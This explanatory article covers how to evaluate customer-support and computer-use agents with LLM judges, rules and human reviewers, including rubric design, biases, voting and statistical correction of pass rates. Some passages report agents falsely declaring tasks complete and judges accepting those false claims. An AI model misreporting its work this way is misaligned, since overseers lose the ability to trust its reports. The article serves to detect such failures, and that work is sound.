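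Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, made a similar comparison for agents that operate phones. Some of their 931 runs came from AndroidWorld, whose rules inspect the state of the phone:

| Runs | Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Websites | GPT-4o, the judge with the highest precision | 69.8% | 83.1% |
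| AndroidWorld | Official rules | 98.6% | 87.2% |
| AndroidWorld | GPT-5-mini judge | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| AndroidWorld | GPT-5.2 judge | 93.7% | 75.6% |

In both studies, the rules made fewer false passes than the judges. But on the websites, the rules failed nearly half of the successful runs, probably in part because some rules matched the text of the answer, as in the Acadia example. This reversed the ranking of two agents on the WebArena tasks. The experts passed 42.3% of GPT-4o's runs and 33.3% of Qwen2.5-VL's, while the rules passed 25.6% and 29.5%.

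The website judges often accepted what the agent wrote as true. One user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped without buying it, but the judge wrote that the agent had "successfully identified and purchased" it. In another run, the agent opened the second product in the first row but described it as the one in the second row, and the judge accepted the description.

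Better evidence makes judges more reliable. Showing four judges of phone agents 48 screenshots from the whole run, instead of only the final one, raised their accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a judge that finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims. It wrongly passed 1% to 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges, and agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. However, it ran on a newer model than the standard versions of the other two, which may account for part of the improvement.

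Rosset and colleagues score the agent's conduct separately from the outcome. An agent that does everything right but meets a login page it can't pass gets credit for its conduct and fails on the outcome. Their judge passes the outcome if a reasonable user would consider the task done. This test is sensible for a task like buying cereal, but the kettle session would probably pass it.

The highest agreement comes from *CUA-Universe* (2026), in which agents work in 16 applications. Three annotators scored the runs again without seeing the judge's scores. Of 480 runs that the judge had accepted, they scored 475 as fully successful and five as partly successful. Of 480 that it had rejected, they scored 25 as fully successful. An LLM judge can therefore be very reliable on some tasks, but the earlier website results show that it may not be reliable on a new one.

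### What a reviewer can settle without a reference

On live traffic, a reviewer has no stored answer but can still compare one part of the record with another:

| Question | Evidence | Kettle session |
|---|---|---|
| Does every figure in the reply come from a tool result or the customer? | Reply, messages, tool results | Yes |
| Did a successful call carry out each action that the agent reports? | Reply, tool results | Yes |
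| Does the ledger match the refund call? | Ledger, tool call | Yes |
| Does the refund match what the customer paid for the damaged item? | Customer's message, order lookup, tool call | No |

Only the last question reveals the error.

The second question is useful for finding false reports of success. Advani also studied AppWorld, in which agents do personal tasks such as sending payments. In 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status, the agent had recorded "success". These agents typically read data without changing it and then declared the task complete. A small program trained on the sequence of calls separated false reports of success from honest reports of failure with an AUROC of 0.95, while the best LLM judge reached 0.54. The program needed labelled runs from the same benchmark for training, so a company would first have to label some of its own sessions. Its score can give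 a reviewer a reason to open a session, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's report was false.

Other questions need evidence from outside the record. The trace can't show whether the kettle was damaged, whether the shop's database had the right price or whether a research report left out an important source that the agent never found. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), reviewers sorted failed runs into genuine agent failures, wrong verdicts by the checker and broken tasks. They used "unclear", like "cannot tell" in the refund criteria, when the evidence could not establish the right verdict.

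## Judging helpfulness and other matters of degree

A reply can be more or less helpful, clear or polite, unlike a refund, which either is $68 or isn't. Companies often have LLM judges rate each reply on a scale for such qualities. Most of these judges would probably give the kettle session a good rating.

### What helpfulness judges look for

AWS's *Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.0* contains the prompts for using that model as a judge in Amazon Bedrock's model evaluation, a separate service from AgentCore. AWS publishes the exact prompts for AgentCore's skill evaluators on a "Prompt templates" page. The Bedrock prompt describes helpfulness as "eager and thoughtful cooperation" and lists twelve factors, such as whether the reply solves the task, suits its audience and avoids unnecessary content. The judge then picks one of seven labels, from "not helpful at all" to "above and beyond", but AWS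 does not define them.

The helpfulness evaluator from Strands Agents has almost the same seven levels, but with a one-line definition of each. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and a reply passes at 0.5, the level for replies that are "adequate but not particularly helpful". Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* includes a broader prompt for judging chat quality on seven criteria: coherence, fluency, instruction following, groundedness, verbosity, collaboration and recall of earlier turns.

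Smaller vendors offer simpler judges. The judge in Comet's *Dialogue helpfulness* receives only the text submitted as the output, so the user has to include any earlier turns in that text. Future AGI's *Is Helpful* describes a judge that returns a pass or fail.

| Evaluator | What the judge reads | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, helpfulness | Request and reply | Seven labels without definitions |
| Strands Agents, helpfulness | Earlier turns, latest request and reply | Seven defined levels, pass at 0.5 |
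| Google Cloud, chat quality | Earlier turns, latest request and reply | Five defined levels |
| Comet, dialogue helpfulness | Whatever text the user submits | A score |
| Future AGI, Is Helpful | Request and reply | Pass or fail |

In the kettle session, the customer receives a polite message, a confirmation and $86. A judge that reads only the request and the reply has no price to compare with the refund, so it could reasonably rate the reply "very helpful". Showing the judge more of the record might not change the rating, because Strands Agents' evaluator takes the user's point of view, and this user gained $18.

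Google Cloud's groundedness criterion, which allows a reply to contain only information from the context, doesn't solve the problem. If the context consists of the customer's messages, a strict judge would mark the reply down because the $86 doesn't appear in them, but it would also mark down a correct reply with $68. If the context includes the tool results, the refund tool's record supports the $86.

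Galileo's *Action Advancement* describes a stricter measure, which requires the reply to move the user closer to a goal, be factually accurate and agree with the tools' outputs. The kettle reply still meets these conditions because it accurately reports that the agent sent $86.

Several of AWS's other prompts tell the judge to ignore correctness: those for coherence, instruction following, tone and the version of completeness that uses a reference. Under the tone prompt, even "a patently incorrect or irrelevant answer" can get the top rating. These exclusions make sense because they stop one mistake from lowering every score, but high scores on all four don't show whether a company's refunds are right.

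Evasive replies also do well under these prompts. AWS tells the judge to give a purely evasive reply a "Yes" for instruction following and to treat it as faithful by default, and says a simple evasion will usually do well on tone. An agent that told every customer "I am unable to help with that request" could therefore get full marks on all three measures.

### Building a judge step by step

PromptLayer, which makes software for managing prompts, has published the history of one of its judges. The first prompt was one line of 103 characters telling the model to assess a message and answer true or false. The judge invented data, answered questions when it should have judged assertions, and was inconsistent on ambiguous cases. The company then told the model to reread the data and not to make anything up, which helped only slightly.

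A fuller prompt prevents some of these failures. This is an invented judge for one part of helpfulness, whether the refund agent's closing message leaves the customer informed:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Role | You are checking a support agent's work. Do not reply to the customer. |
| Material | The customer's messages, the tool calls with their results, and the closing message |
| Criterion | The closing message tells the customer how much the agent refunded and when the money will arrive. |
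| Leave out | Ignore politeness, length and whether the amount is right. |
| Levels | Clear: it gives both facts. Partly clear: it gives one. Unclear: it gives neither. |
| Missing evidence | Answer "cannot tell" if the trace lacks the closing message. |
| Example 1 | "I've refunded $68. It will reach your card by Friday." Clear |
| Example 2 | "Thank you so much for your patience! We truly value you, and our team is always here to help." Unclear |
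| Order of the answer | Quote the words that decide the verdict, then give the verdict. |

The kettle session's closing message would get "partly clear", because it gives the amount but no date.

AWS recommends starting the prompt with the judge's role so that the model does not confuse judging the task with doing it. This was one of the faults in PromptLayer's one-line version.

The judge should be given everything its instructions mention. AWS's published prompt for judging correctness without a reference includes an instruction that a correct reply should contain the same information as the reference response, but it supplies only the question and the reply. The judge has to ignore the instruction or make up a reference. Anyone who reads the prompt can find this mistake, which is a good reason to prefer evaluators whose prompts are public.

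The judge should not see the name of the agent's model, the scores from other evaluators or the customer's rating. None of these is evidence about what the closing message contains, but any of them could sway the verdict.

**Each judge should rate only one dimension.** A sample judge in AWS's documentation uses a single scale for both accuracy and scope. The agent it evaluates is supposed to answer only questions about weather and mathematics. The judge rates accuracy from "Very Good" to "Very Poor", but must also give "Very Poor" to any answer outside those subjects. A correct answer about history and a wrong answer about rain could then get the same score, and the developer would have to read the judge's explanations to tell them apart.

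Microsoft's *Implement LLM-as-judge evaluation for multi-agent systems* recommends splitting an evaluation among specialised judges. This costs more because four judges with five runs each, for example, would make 20 model calls for every reply. A company could save money by using code for the parts that code can check, such as whether the closing message contains an amount.

**Worked examples.** Google Cloud suggests starting with five to ten worked examples, while AWS suggests one to three. Borderline cases are the most useful, since a judge can score obvious ones with little guidance. Google Cloud's example of an incoherent text, in which purple monkeys jump onto a submarine, is too obvious to help a judge choose between a score of 2 and a score of 3.

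Each level on a rating scale needs a definition that distinguishes it from its neighbours. In Google Cloud's prompt for rating summaries, the definitions of a 5 and a 4 are practically the same. Both describe a summary that follows the instructions and is grounded, concise and fluent, so reviewers have only the words "very good" and "good" to separate them. A longer version of the prompt distinguishes the two levels by adding agreement with a reference summary to the definition of a 5.

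Arize's *Evaluator best practices* argues against simply asking a judge to rate a reply from 1 to 5. The judge can't refer back to the replies it rated earlier, so it can't keep its ratings consistent by comparing replies. Arize recommends named categories, which software then converts into numbers. The names alone may not make ratings consistent, though, because one reviewer could use "very helpful" for any competent reply and another only for an unusually good one.

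A judge should give its reason before its score. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation that follows the score can't affect it and may only justify it. AWS's closing instruction already asks for the reason first, so AWS warns users against adding formatting instructions, which could confuse the judge. Asking the judge to quote the record also gives a reviewer something to check.

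A rating scale should have a "cannot tell" option separate from its midpoint. In AWS's completeness prompt, "Neutral/Mixed" covers both replies with about half of the necessary information and cases where the right amount is unclear. In the coherence prompt, the same label means the judge is unsure whether the reasoning is correct. A company with many such ratings wouldn't know whether to improve the agent or the judge.

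The prompt also has to specify the verdict for a session that contains a failure but is also missing evidence. AWS's sample judge for assertions returns FAIL if any assertion fails and INCONCLUSIVE if the session contains too little information. Suppose the agent skipped the identity check and the refund amount is missing from the trace. Both rules apply, so two runs of the judge might give different verdicts. The company could add a rule that a definite failure takes priority.

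### What a threshold hides

A graded scale preserves differences that a pass-or-fail result loses, but many platforms then convert the grade to pass or fail. The judges in Microsoft's *Custom evaluators* can use a whole-number scale defined by the user. Microsoft's Intent Resolution uses a threshold to convert its five-point rating to pass or fail.

The following figures are invented. Three agents each send 100 replies, and a judge rates them on Strands Agents' scale:

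| Agent | Ratings | Average | Pass rate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 "very helpful", 20 "somewhat helpful" | 0.80 | 100% |
| B | 100 "neutral/mixed" | 0.50 | 100% |
| C | 50 "above and beyond", 50 "not helpful at all" | 0.50 | 50% |

A and B have the same pass rate, although every customer of A got a better reply than B's customers did. B and C have the same average, although half of C's customers got no help. Publishing the number of replies at each level makes both differences visible.

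Averaging also treats the steps between levels as equal. On this scale, moving one reply from "not helpful at all" to "very unhelpful" raises the average as much as moving it from "very helpful" to "above and beyond". A support manager may not value the two changes equally.

The number of levels on a scale can also change whether a response passes. For systems that answer from retrieved documents, AWS uses a six-level helpfulness scale with no neutral label. "Somewhat helpful" scores 3 out of 5 on this scale and 4 out of 6 on the seven-level scale, or 0.60 and 0.67 if each score is divided by its maximum. With a pass mark of 0.65, a "somewhat helpful" response would pass only on the seven-level scale.

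A yes-or-no judgment is usually better when someone has to act on it, for example by stopping a release. A graded one is better for comparing two versions of an agent that both do acceptable work. For the closing message, the company can get both kinds of judgment by asking separately whether the message states the amount and whether it states the date. Tone is harder to split into separate questions.

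### Why some criteria must be required

ADK's rubric evaluators answer yes or no to each criterion and average the results. Several of ADK's examples set the pass mark at 0.8. A refund session that meets nine of ten criteria scores 0.9 and would pass at that mark, even if the one it failed was "The agent confirmed the customer's identity before the refund". The kettle session would also score 0.9 if the refund amount were its only failure.

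The failure lowers the score even less in longer conversations. ADK's evaluator for final responses averages the criteria within each turn and then averages the turns. If one of ten turns scores 0.9 and the others score 1, the conversation scores 0.99.

Giving the identity criterion more weight works only until enough other criteria are added. Suppose it has a weight of 3, nine other criteria have a weight of 1, and the pass mark is 0.8. A session that fails only the identity check scores 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75, and fails overall. But if the company later adds five more criteria of weight 1, the same session scores 14 ÷ 17, or 0.82, and passes.

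It is safer to make such criteria required:

session passes = every required criterion passes, and the average of the others reaches the pass mark

For the refund agent, the division might look like this:

| Required | Averaged |
|---|---|
| Identity confirmed before the refund | Closing message gives the amount and date |
| Refund equals the amount due | Tone is polite |
| A person approved any refund above $100 | No needless tool calls |
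| Ledger shows exactly one refund | Agent answered the customer's other questions |

The kettle session fails under this rule, even if the agent was polite. In ADK, the company could put the required criteria in a separate evaluator with a pass mark of 1.0, as ADK does in its example for tool use. If the evidence for a required criterion is missing, the session should go to a reviewer, because neither a pass nor a fail would be justified.

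Every required criterion adds a chance that an evaluator's mistake will fail a good session, so the list of required criteria should be short, and code should check as many of them as possible.

### Repeated runs and majority votes

An LLM judge's verdict may change between runs, so Strands Agents advises users to combine several verdicts. One way is to take a majority vote over five runs, as ADK's examples do.

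If each run is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, then five votes give the wrong majority with probability:

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

The terms cover three, four and five wrong votes. For an error rate of 20%, they add up to 5.8%:

| Runs | Wrong majority verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% |

However, one judge's errors are rarely independent. If the judge mistakes the order total for the kettle's price in every run, all five votes will agree on the wrong answer. If the 20% error rate comes entirely from sessions that the judge always misunderstands, voting leaves the rate at 20%.

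In practice, some errors will be random and others won't. Suppose the judge always gets the same 15% of sessions wrong and makes random errors on the rest, for an overall error rate that is still 20%. Taking the majority of five votes would remove nearly all the random errors, but the error rate would fall only to about 15.2%. Voting can even increase the error rate on difficult sessions. If the judge is wrong 60% of the time about a certain kind of session, the majority of five will be wrong 68% of the time.

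Using several different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either, as the jury in *AgentJudgeBench* showed. Repeating AWS's sample judge for assertions would add little, because it runs at a temperature of 0, the least random setting.

If a judge's votes split three to two, the criterion may be ambiguous or the evidence thin, and a reviewer could look at the session. Galileo's Action Advancement preserves the split by returning a percentage. Any score below 100% means that at least one judge saw no progress on any of the user's goals.

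### Length, position and model family

A bias pushes verdicts in the same direction each time, so more votes don't remove it. Length is hard to deal with because a long reply may contain more useful information or just more words. Yang and colleagues' study of lawyers suggests that human experts have the same difficulty.

The examples that vendors publish could teach a judge to favour length, because the better texts are also longer. Strands Agents illustrates its scale with replies to someone who wants to reset a password. The "somewhat helpful" reply has 9 words, the "very helpful" one about 35 and the "above and beyond" one nearly 70. Google Cloud's coherence examples, which go into the judge's prompt, have 19 words for a score of 1, 45 for a 3 and 105 for a 5. Including a short reply with a high score and a long one with a low score, as in the refund judge above, would reduce this risk.

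Rubrics may reduce the effect of length on scores if padding can't change the answers to their questions. For example, ten extra sentences of thanks don't affect whether a message states the refund amount. A rubric probably helps less if conciseness is one of many factors behind a single rating, as in the AWS and Google Cloud prompts, because the judge decides how much each factor counts.

When the lawyers scored documents with rubrics, they barely favoured the better ones. The better documents were usually longer, so the scores can't have followed length closely. The rubrics may have reduced the lawyers' bias towards length, or the rubrics may have missed real differences in quality.

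Confident language can also mislead a judge, as Advani found when agents falsely claimed to have completed tasks. A rubric is unlikely to help if the judge bases its answers on the agent's claims instead of the tool results.

The order in which a judge sees two replies can affect which one it picks. Google Cloud's comparison templates always put the existing system's reply first and the new system's second. Suppose the replies are equally good but the judge picks the first one 60% of the time. In 200 comparisons, the new system would win about 80 and lose about 120, and the company might reject it only because its replies came second. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only when the same reply wins twice. The rest are ties, which Google Cloud's scale already labels "SAME".

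A judge may also favour replies from models made by its own developer. In Rupawalla's banking tasks, two judges from rival companies rarely disagreed on specific criteria, which puts a rough limit on this bias for such criteria. If the graded work included models from either judge's company, a strong preference for them would probably have caused more disagreement. The bias could still be larger on open questions such as helpfulness.

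A company can measure the effect on its own sessions with two agents and two judges. In this invented example, agent X and judge X use one model family, and agent Y and judge Y use another:

| Judge | Passes for agent X | Passes for agent Y | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Judge Y | 85% | 83% | 2 points |

Agent X may be better, so the 10-point difference alone is not evidence of bias. But both judges rated the same replies, and judge X favoured agent X by 8 points more than judge Y did. Human verdicts would show which judge is more accurate.

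The effect of length is easier to test. The company can add two sentences that repeat information already in a reply, then check how often the rating changes. It should first run the judge twice on the unchanged replies, because some ratings will change by chance.

### Should users or experts set the standard?

Strands Agents defines helpfulness from the user's perspective, so the user is the natural person to ask. Only the user knows whether a message was confusing or whether they had to write again, so an LLM judge has to guess. Users' ratings are also inexpensive to collect and reflect real requests, including ones that no test writer imagined.

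However, users judge the result they got, so an agent that gave money away would get high ratings. The customer with the kettle would probably give the agent full marks, and a customer who returned an item 12 days late might give the lowest mark to an agent that correctly refused a refund. Users also can't see most of the record, so they wouldn't know if the agent had opened someone else's account.

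Customers who rate a conversation may not be typical either. Suppose 900 of 1,000 customers are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied customers leave a rating and 30% of the others do, the company receives 45 good ratings and 30 bad ones. Satisfaction appears to be 60% when it is 90%. If an update made unhappy customers less likely to respond, the score would rise even if the agent had not improved.

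Experts know the policy, can read the whole trace, and can recognise qualities that nobody put into a rubric. Expert preference is therefore a good standard for work whose quality is hard to define, such as the lawyers' documents. But experts are expensive, they disagree with each other, and length may influence their choices. An expert in refund policy may also think a message is clear when a customer would not understand it.

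The right authority depends on what is being judged. The policy and the order determine the refund amount, whatever the customer thinks of it. An experienced support worker is better placed to judge whether the agent should have offered an exception. To find out whether the agent was clear, the company should ask customers something more specific than "How helpful was this conversation?" It could ask "Do you know when your money will arrive?" and compare the answers with the judge's ratings of the closing messages.

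## Testing an evaluator against human reviewers

An LLM judge can agree with human reviewers on 88% of sessions and still miss 40% of the failures. A company can find this out only by comparing the judge's verdicts with those of people who have read the same sessions. It should compare them separately for each criterion, because a judge that recognises a clear closing message may be poor at checking refund amounts.

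### Choosing and labelling the sessions

The comparison takes six steps:

1. Collect sessions, including enough that fail the criterion.
2. Have two reviewers label each session without seeing the judge's verdict or each other's labels.
3. Record how often the reviewers agree, then settle their disputes.
4. Divide the sessions into a tuning part and a test part.
5. Improve the judge's prompt using only the tuning part.
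6. Run the finished judge on the test part, and count its errors on good and bad sessions separately.

A random sample usually contains too few failures to measure a judge's detection rate precisely. If 5% of sessions fail, a random sample of 200 contains about ten failures. If the judge catches six of them, its estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83%. The company can find more failures through complaints and code-based checks, or create them by deliberately adding errors to good sessions.

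Looking for failures mainly among the sessions a judge has failed can make its detection rate look too high. Suppose the judge fails 160 of 1,000 sessions, and reviewers read all 160 plus a tenth of the 840 it passed. They find 120 bad sessions in the first group and 8 in the second. The judge seems to have caught 120 of 128 bad sessions, or 94%. But reviewers read only a tenth of the passed sessions, so the judge probably missed about 80 bad sessions, not 8. Its real detection rate is therefore about 120 out of 200, or 60%.

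Two reviewers are better than one because even careful reviewers miss defects. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Two annotators labelled 80 test conversations without seeing the judge's output. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.61. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, and both flagged 8 of the same ones. Seven of the eight conversations that only one annotator flagged turned out to have real defects. If the 8 that both flagged also had real defects, one annotator found at most 9 of 15 defects.

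Zhang and colleagues report the kappa measured before the annotators discussed their differences. This is the right figure to publish, since agreement after a discussion doesn't show whether the criterion was clear.

The tuning and test parts must stay separate because a prompt can fit a small sample by luck. If a company tried 20 prompts that each catch 60% of failures on average, and tested them all on the same 20 failures, the highest-scoring prompt would probably catch about 16, or 80%. Any worked examples in the judge's prompt should also come from the tuning part.

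### Does the judge's verdict sway reviewers?

People's numerical estimates tend to move towards a number they have already seen, even an uninformative one, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines whether LLM judges behave similarly when they see an earlier score, and concludes in its subtitle that "Prior Scores Compromise Evaluation Independence".

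*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that crowdworkers shifted their labels towards a language model's suggestions, an effect called anchoring. The task was deliberately ambiguous, which probably made the suggestions more persuasive. The paper does not establish whether experts would resist them better. A refund specialist comparing $86 with $68 has less reason to defer to a model than a crowdworker making a subjective judgment.

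Neither study shows whether a verdict with an explanation sways reviewers more than a verdict alone. It might, because an explanation directs reviewers to one part of the trace and they may not search the rest. A company could test this with 40 sessions where the correct verdict is certain and the judge got it wrong. One group of reviewers would see no judge output, another only the verdict, and a third the verdict and explanation. If the groups labelled 36, 32 and 27 sessions correctly, seeing the verdict would have led to four more errors, and adding the explanation to another five.

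After reviewers have recorded their labels, the evaluator's explanations can still help them find faults they overlooked. If reviewers then revise their labels, the company should keep both the original and the revised versions.

### What 88% agreement hides

In this invented example, reviewers have settled their labels on a test set of 200 sessions:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
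| Reviewers pass | 152 | 8 | 160 |
| Reviewers fail | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

The judge agrees with the reviewers on 176 sessions, or 88%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.59. But a judge that passed everything would agree on 80%. Two other numbers are more informative:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of good sessions that the judge passes: 152 ÷ 160, or 95%.
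- **Specificity** is the share of bad sessions that the judge fails: 24 ÷ 40, or 60%.

Some authors swap the two names because they treat a defect, not a pass, as the positive result.

The judge misses 16 of the 40 failures, which gives a detection rate of 60%. Because the test has so few failures, the 95% interval for that rate is wide, from about 45% to 74%.

Agreement and kappa also depend on how common failures are, as they do when comparing two reviewers. With the same sensitivity and specificity but only 5% failures, agreement would rise to 93% and kappa would fall to 0.44.

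A specificity of 60% is too low for a judge that is supposed to stop individual bad refunds. It may be enough for estimating how often the agent fails, provided the company corrects for the judge's errors.

### Correcting a measured pass rate

The judge passes most good sessions and some bad ones, and both count towards its measured pass rate:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

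Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

measured rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the judge in the example, the denominator is 0.95 + 0.60 − 1, or 0.55. If the dashboard shows a pass rate of 84%, the true rate is (0.84 − 0.40) ÷ 0.55, or 80%. If it later shows 73%, the true rate is 0.33 ÷ 0.55, or 60%. The dashboard therefore shows a fall of 11 percentage points when the true rate has fallen by 20.

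With these error rates, the measured rate would be about 95% for an agent that never failed and 40% for one that always failed. A measured rate of 97% over many sessions would give a corrected rate above 100%, a sign that the error rates no longer apply.

The formula assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on new traffic as on the labelled sessions. The share of good sessions can differ between the two, so the company can include extra failures in its labelled set, as long as it doesn't favour failures that are easy or hard for the judge to detect.

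No correction is possible if an evaluator never fails anything, because its sensitivity is then 1 and its specificity 0, which makes the denominator zero. Zhang and colleagues found such a case in one batch of 100 conversations, where the ordering agent's automatic gate reported no failures but human review confirmed 23 defects.

The main reason was the gate's rule, not the language model. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed assertion, and it didn't use the judge's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these notes changed the gate's result. Nobody measured how many of the notes were right, so they don't show that the judge was accurate. But a company should test the verdict that people act on, as well as the judge's scores and notes.

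### Intervals for corrected scores

A corrected rate is uncertain because the dashboard covers a limited number of sessions and because the company estimated the judge's error rates from a small labelled set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine both sources of uncertainty:

variance = [m(1 − m) ÷ n + t² × a(1 − a) ÷ G + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b) ÷ B] ÷ (a + b − 1)²

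Here m is the measured rate on n sessions, t is the corrected rate, a is the sensitivity estimated from G good sessions, and b is the specificity estimated from B bad ones. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side, and Lee and colleagues add a small adjustment for small samples. If each dashboard figure covers 1,000 sessions, the results are:

| Dashboard | 95% interval ignoring the judge's errors | Corrected rate | 95% interval with correction |
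|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 82–86% | 80% | 71–88% |
| 73% | 70–76% | 60% | 46–71% |

Neither of the narrow intervals in the second column contains the corrected rate. For the 73% reading, about three-quarters of the variance comes from having only 40 failures in the labelled set. Adding dashboard sessions would hardly reduce the margin of error, but with 160 labelled failures and the same detection rate, it would shrink from about 13 points to 8.

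The fall between the two readings is easier to establish than either level, because both corrected rates use the same error estimates and much of the uncertainty cancels out. Calculated the same way, the interval for the fall is about 11 to 29 points, again assuming the judge's error rates didn't change.

Lee and colleagues tested their intervals on human preferences between chatbot answers. Between 95% and 99% of the intervals contained the true win rate, depending on the model being judged, but they were wide, at 18 to 27 points. None of the seven judges examined on this benchmark produced a more precise estimate than the one calculated directly from the human labels.

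The same is true of the refund judge. If reviewers labelled 200 random sessions from the period when the dashboard showed 73%, their estimate of the pass rate would have a margin of error of about 7 points, compared with 13 for the corrected judge. For a single estimate, the company would do better to use its reviewers. The judge becomes worthwhile when the company can reuse one labelled set for many weeks or wants a verdict on every session.

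Another method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the judge's average error on a labelled sample from its pass rate on all sessions. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples, if the labelled sessions are drawn at random from the same traffic.

That condition matters because, as Lee and colleagues show, prediction-powered inference is biased when the true pass rate has changed since the labelling. In the example's labelled set, the judge passed 84% and the reviewers 80%, so the average error is 4 points. Subtracting 4 points from a later reading of 73% gives 69%, whereas the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 60%. Prediction-powered inference suits a company that labels a fresh random sample each time, while the Rogan–Gladen formula suits one that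 reuses old labels and has good reason to think the judge's error rates are stable.

A company can also use simulation to estimate an interval for the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 others. The researchers then drew 10,000 new samples of papers from their data, varied the error rates at random each time and recalculated the corrected rate. They took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The method assumes constant error rates across all 65,704 pairs, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

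### Two published checks

ToolRobustBench tests how well agents cope with disturbed tool calls, such as a renamed tool or a result with missing fields. A program grades the agents. To check it, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, had people label 140 records without seeing the program's labels, unlike the reviewers in *AgentJudgeBench*, who saw the scores first:

| Label | Comparable records | Agreement | κ |
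|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 86 | 89.5% | 0.78 |
| Observed error | 86 | 83.7% | 0.79 |
| Primary error (its earliest cause) | 86 | 81.4% | 0.76 |
| Status after the call | 140 | 90.7% | 0.73 |
| Whether to retry | 140 | 95.7% | 0.87 |
| Type of runtime failure | 139 | 92.1% | 0.77 |

The figures for task success leave out 54 records with unclear judgments. Those records were presumably harder to label, so the agreement on the other 86 probably overstates how well the program would agree with human reviewers across all the records.

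The last three rows have a different problem. Only 30 of the 140 records involved a runtime disturbance, and the rules required the label "not applicable" for the other 110. The published kappas are consistent with counting these 110 as agreements. If so, agreement on the records where the question applied was about 57% for status, 80% for retrying and 62% for the type of failure. The label with the highest published agreement still has the highest, but agreement on status looks much lower than on task success.

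Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4.5 label the records. Its labels for task success matched people's 80.2% of the time, less often than the program's did. The audit therefore gives some support for grading such tasks with code, but it provides little evidence about how well a newer LLM judge would do.

The check in Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, does concern an LLM judge. They trained a small agent partly on the verdicts of Qwen3-235B, and compared that judge and a smaller one with human labels on 100 traces:

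| Criterion | What must be true | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | The answer completes everything the user requested | 89% | 89% |
| Faithfulness | Tool results support the claims attributed to them | 83% | 76% |
| Utility | The tool results contain enough evidence for the task | 81% | 78% |

The judge did best on quality, perhaps because the other two criteria require a closer reading of the tool results. But the ranking of the criteria is uncertain because there were only 100 traces. The confidence interval runs from about 81% to 94% for a score of 89%, and from about 72% to 88% for a score of 81%.

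Yue and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable enough for training. Their figures are hard to interpret without the number of good and bad traces, because a judge that always approved would also score well if most traces were good. The agent earned the full answer reward only if the judge approved all three criteria, and all three verdicts were right on between 53% and 81% of the traces, depending on how much the errors overlapped.

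### Why the figures do not transfer

A judge's specificity, the share of failures it catches, depends on which kinds of failure the agent makes. Suppose the 40 failures in the refund example included 20 refunds that the agent announced but never sent, of which the judge caught 18, and 20 refunds of the wrong amount, of which it caught 6. Engineers then fix most of the unsent refunds, so that wrong amounts make up three-quarters of the failures. The judge's specificity drops from 60% to 45%, although it still catches each kind of failure at the same rate. A dashboard pass rate of 73%, which used to correspond to a true pass rate of 60%, would now correspond to 45%.

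Changing the agent's model can have a similar effect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on two older models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma 3's.

Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than the other model, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that false gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero, because the correction divided by a small number. Prediction-powered estimates with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead.

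Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and publishing them with their intervals. Two models should not share a correction if these rates clearly differ between them. Even when the rates are similar, a shared correction can give the wrong result if the models are nearly tied. On mathematics, where the true difference was 0.3 points, the shared correction still produced a clear but false advantage for Qwen.

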